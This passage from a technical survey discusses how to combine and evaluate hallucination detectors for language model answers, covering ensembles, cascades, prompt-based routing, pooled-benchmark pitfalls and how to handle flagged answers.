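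The developer can still measure r and f on labelled answers if their share of hallucinations differs from the running system's, then apply the system's real base rate. These measurements are often imprecise. If a detector catches 40 of 50 labelled hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 80% ± 11 points. The developer should measure the final cost on answers not used to choose the threshold.

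### Reporting error against the share of questions answered

Withholding flagged answers lowers the system's error rate but also reduces the number of questions it answers. In the base-rate example with 400 hallucinations, the system would answer 56% of the questions and get 14% of those wrong, compared with 40% if it answered everything. A different threshold would change both the share of questions answered and the error rate.

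To compare thresholds, the developer sorts the answers from least to most suspicious and calculates the error rate for the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. Someone who needs an error rate below 5% can then read from the resulting curve what share of questions the system could still answer.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, use the same idea with accuracy in place of error, and summarise the curve by the area under it (AURAC). AURAC depends on the model as well as the detector. A detector that sorts answers at random has an expected AURAC equal to the model's accuracy, so a poor detector on an accurate model can have a higher AURAC than a good detector on a less accurate model.

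An accuracy figure can mislead if it's reported without the share of questions answered. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept only Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to NQ-Open questions with a confidence above 0.6, accuracy rose from 28% to 63%. Since 28% of all answers were correct, they can't have kept more than 0.28/0.63, or 44%, of them.

### Flagging when either detector fires

The simplest way to combine two detectors is to flag an answer if either one does. Suppose each detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, and their errors are independent. Both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of hallucinations, so together they catch 96%. But both accept only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of correct answers, so together they wrongly flag 36%.

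If a flag from either detector is enough, 1,000 answers containing 50 hallucinations would produce 390 flags, of which 48 (12%) are right. Requiring both detectors to agree would catch only 64% of hallucinations but wrongly flag just 4% of correct answers, producing 70 flags, of which 32 (46%) are right. Requiring agreement therefore suits cases where reviewers have little time. The "either" rule is better when missing a hallucination would do serious harm.

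Real detectors often miss the same errors. Suppose 15% of hallucinations are confident errors that neither detector can catch. Each detector still catches 80% overall, so it must catch about 94% of the rest. If their misses among the rest are independent, the pair catches nearly all of those, or about 85% of all hallucinations. The second detector adds 5 percentage points instead of 16, and the false alarm rate can still rise to 36%.

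Token probabilities and repeated samples overlap in this way, which is probably why Gabriel and Wang gained little by combining them. Either works better in combination with a detector that uses outside evidence, such as retrieval or a second model. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multiple Uncertainty Sources* tries to account for overlap by mathematically separating the information that several signals share from the information unique to each.

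### Learning how much weight to give each detector

A rule based on flags ignores how strongly each detector suspects an answer. An ensemble combines the scores themselves. Bouchard and Chauhan convert every score to a confidence between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average,

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. If a sampling score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.7 and a token-probability score of 0.4 has a weight of 0.3, the combined confidence is 0.75.

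The developer chooses the weights with a set of labelled answers. They can find the weights that give the highest AUROC and then pick a threshold, or search for the weights and threshold together to maximize a measure such as F1. The second option fits the weights to one trade-off between misses and false alarms, so it makes sense only if the measure reflects how harmful each kind of error is.

The version of Bouchard and Chauhan's paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* dates from November 2025. They report that the ensemble beat the best individual score in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1, across six question sets and four models. This comparison is demanding because a developer wouldn't know in advance which individual score would be best.

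The improvements can be small, however, and the ensemble sometimes does worse than the best single score. In the early version of the study, the ensemble's F1 for Gemini 1.0 Pro was 0.62 on the arithmetic set GSM8K, compared with 0.58 for the best single score. On PopQA, the ensemble scored 0.49 and the best single score 0.53. Much of the ensemble's value may therefore be that it keeps developers from picking a bad detector. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, but most of the individual scores beat it, so a more flexible way of combining scores isn't necessarily better.

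A learned combination can also give too much weight to a detector trained on the same labelled answers. *HALT-RAG* (2025) combines two entailment models with measures of word overlap. To guard against this leakage, it divides the labelled data into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

### BEACON and the danger of pooled results

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) combines far more signals. The method generates about 30 outputs for each question, including 25 random samples, an answer with step-by-step reasoning, and an answer to a reworded version of the question. It turns these outputs into 31 measurements, such as semantic entropy and the similarity between the direct answer and the step-by-step one. A classifier made of many small decision trees then estimates the probability of a hallucination.

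On Mistral-7B's answers to seven question sets, BEACON had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. Bera and colleagues conclude that combining signals is essential.

But these figures pool the seven question sets, whose hallucination rates range from 27% for the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ to 85% for the multi-step questions in MuSiQue. As with the mix of tasks in RAGTruth, a classifier can score well just by recognising which set a question came from. Given the sizes and hallucination rates that Bera and colleagues list, a detector that scored every answer with its question set's average hallucination rate would have an AUROC of about 0.78, even though it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one within any set.

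When Bera and colleagues trained and tested BEACON within each dataset, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 on BoolQ to 0.75 on TruthfulQA and averaged 0.63. The smaller training sets may account for some of the drop. Bera and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately for each dataset, which should hide some of the differences between datasets. But semantic entropy over five samples can take only a few values, and rescaling turns each into a number specific to that dataset, so the classifier might still identify the dataset from it.

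The comparison with semantic entropy also changes two things at once, because BEACON learned from labelled answers and the single scores did not. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on semantic entropy and the name of the question set. The labels are uncertain too, since an answer counted as correct only if its sentence representation was close enough to that of a reference answer.

A version with five generations and four measurements reached 0.780, against 0.789 for the full method in the same comparison, so most of the full method's 30 generations seem unnecessary. Neither version is likely to help with confident errors. BEACON scored only 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that have no answer. Bera and colleagues attribute this to Mistral-7B inventing answers without showing any uncertainty.

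### Sending doubtful answers to a more expensive check

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every answer and an expensive one only on answers where the first result is inconclusive. If the first check costs $0.01 per answer, the second costs $0.10, and 30% of answers need both, checking 1,000 answers costs $40. Running both checks on every answer would cost $110.

Xue and colleagues built a cascade for models that return only text. It samples several answers and uses an entailment model to measure how much the answers disagree. The system accepts the answer if disagreement is below a low threshold and flags it if disagreement is above a high one. In between, a second language model answers the same question several times, and the system decides based on how much the two models' answers disagree.

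Another of their experiments supports using a second model. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the full table of comparisons between one model's samples, as an estimate of the best score any method could get from that table. Existing methods such as Kernel Language Entropy were already close to this limit. Adding comparisons with a second model raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker than the first. A simple weighted average of the disagreement among the first model's samples and the disagreement between the two models came close to the new limit.

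The cascade misses any hallucination on which all the samples agree, because it never checks those answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and all the samples agree on 700 answers, 20 of which are hallucinated. Even with a perfect second check, the cascade can catch at most 80 of the 100 errors. The 20 it misses are the confident errors, for which outside evidence would have been most useful. *SAC3* (2023), an earlier method, avoids this gap by sampling a second model and rewording the question even when the first model's samples agree, but this takes more computation.

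A developer can keep the cascade and also send some confident answers to the second check. Two groups are worth including:

- High-stakes answers, such as those that state a drug dose or cite a court case, should always get the second check.
- A random share of the remaining confident answers shows how many errors the cascade is missing.

Randomly checking 5% of the 700 confident answers would add 35 checks and find, on average, only one of the 20 errors. But after 20 such batches, the developer would have 700 checks and about 20 errors, enough to estimate that 3% of confident answers are wrong, give or take about 1 percentage point. If that is too many, the developer can lower the threshold for the second check.

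### Choosing the check from the question

Another way to save money is to decide whether an answer needs checking based on the prompt, before looking at the model's confidence. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes a system called HaluGate that first classifies whether a prompt needs fact-checking. "When was Einstein born?" does, and a request for a poem about autumn doesn't. vLLM reports that HaluGate takes 76 to 162 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-4 as a judge. A wrong birth date still gets checked even if the model is confident, but false claims go unchecked if the classifier exempts the prompt.

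*HalluScan*, from May 2026, tests a router that predicts the risk of hallucination from features such as the question's complexity and the answer's length. It sends high-risk answers to retrieval, medium-risk ones to an entailment model and the rest to a check that needs less compute. The paper reports that this cut the average time per question from 18.5 to 9.4 seconds, while AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. However, the risk classifier was trained on the full benchmark results, which probably included the test questions. The paper also times the check for agreement between samples at less than a millisecond, which leaves out the time needed to generate the samples.

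The benchmark's main result is an average AUROC of 0.88 for the entailment model and 0.66 for retrieval, but the two methods may not have had the same information. The entailment model compared each claim with the best-matching passage in the "input context". The paper describes such passages for only one of the three question sets, Natural Questions, and doesn't explain what the context was for TruthfulQA or for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. If the context included the reference answers, the entailment model could compare claims with them while the retrieval method had to search, so the gap in scores wouldn't show that searching for evidence makes detection worse.

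Also, only eight questions came from each set. The paper's conclusion gives different results, based on smaller models and 50 questions per set, with scores of 0.58 for the entailment model and 0.45 for retrieval. These figures don't establish which method is better, or that the router would save as much elsewhere.

### What to do with a flagged answer

**Abstaining** is the simplest response, and it works best when most flags are right. In the example with 50 hallucinations, 190 of the 230 withheld answers would have been correct, so users would lose nearly five correct answers for every hallucination they avoided. Showing the answer with a warning may be better in that case, if mistakes would do little harm.

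Retrieving evidence takes more resources, but it can show that an answer is correct as well as confirm an error. It is a natural next step when token probabilities, repeated samples or a probe flag an answer, since these methods can detect a possible error but can't supply the right answer. If the search finds nothing, the system can tell the user that it couldn't confirm the claim.

**Revising** works best when the model has new evidence to work from. Without it, the model may replace one guess with another. Suppose a system keeps generating answers until one passes the detector, and the model gets the question wrong every time. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each wrong answer, the chance that at least one of five wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts and check the final answer with a different detector.

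**Sending the answer to a person** is the most expensive option per answer, but a detector helps reviewers find more hallucinations with the same number of checks. Checking 230 answers at random would find about 12 of the 50 hallucinations, while checking the 230 flagged ones would find 40. If reviewers can't check every flag, they should start with the answers where a mistake would do the most harm and the score most strongly suggests a hallucination. They also need to see which claim was flagged and any evidence against it. When five out of six flags are false alarms, reviewers who have to search a long answer for the problem may soon start approving everything.
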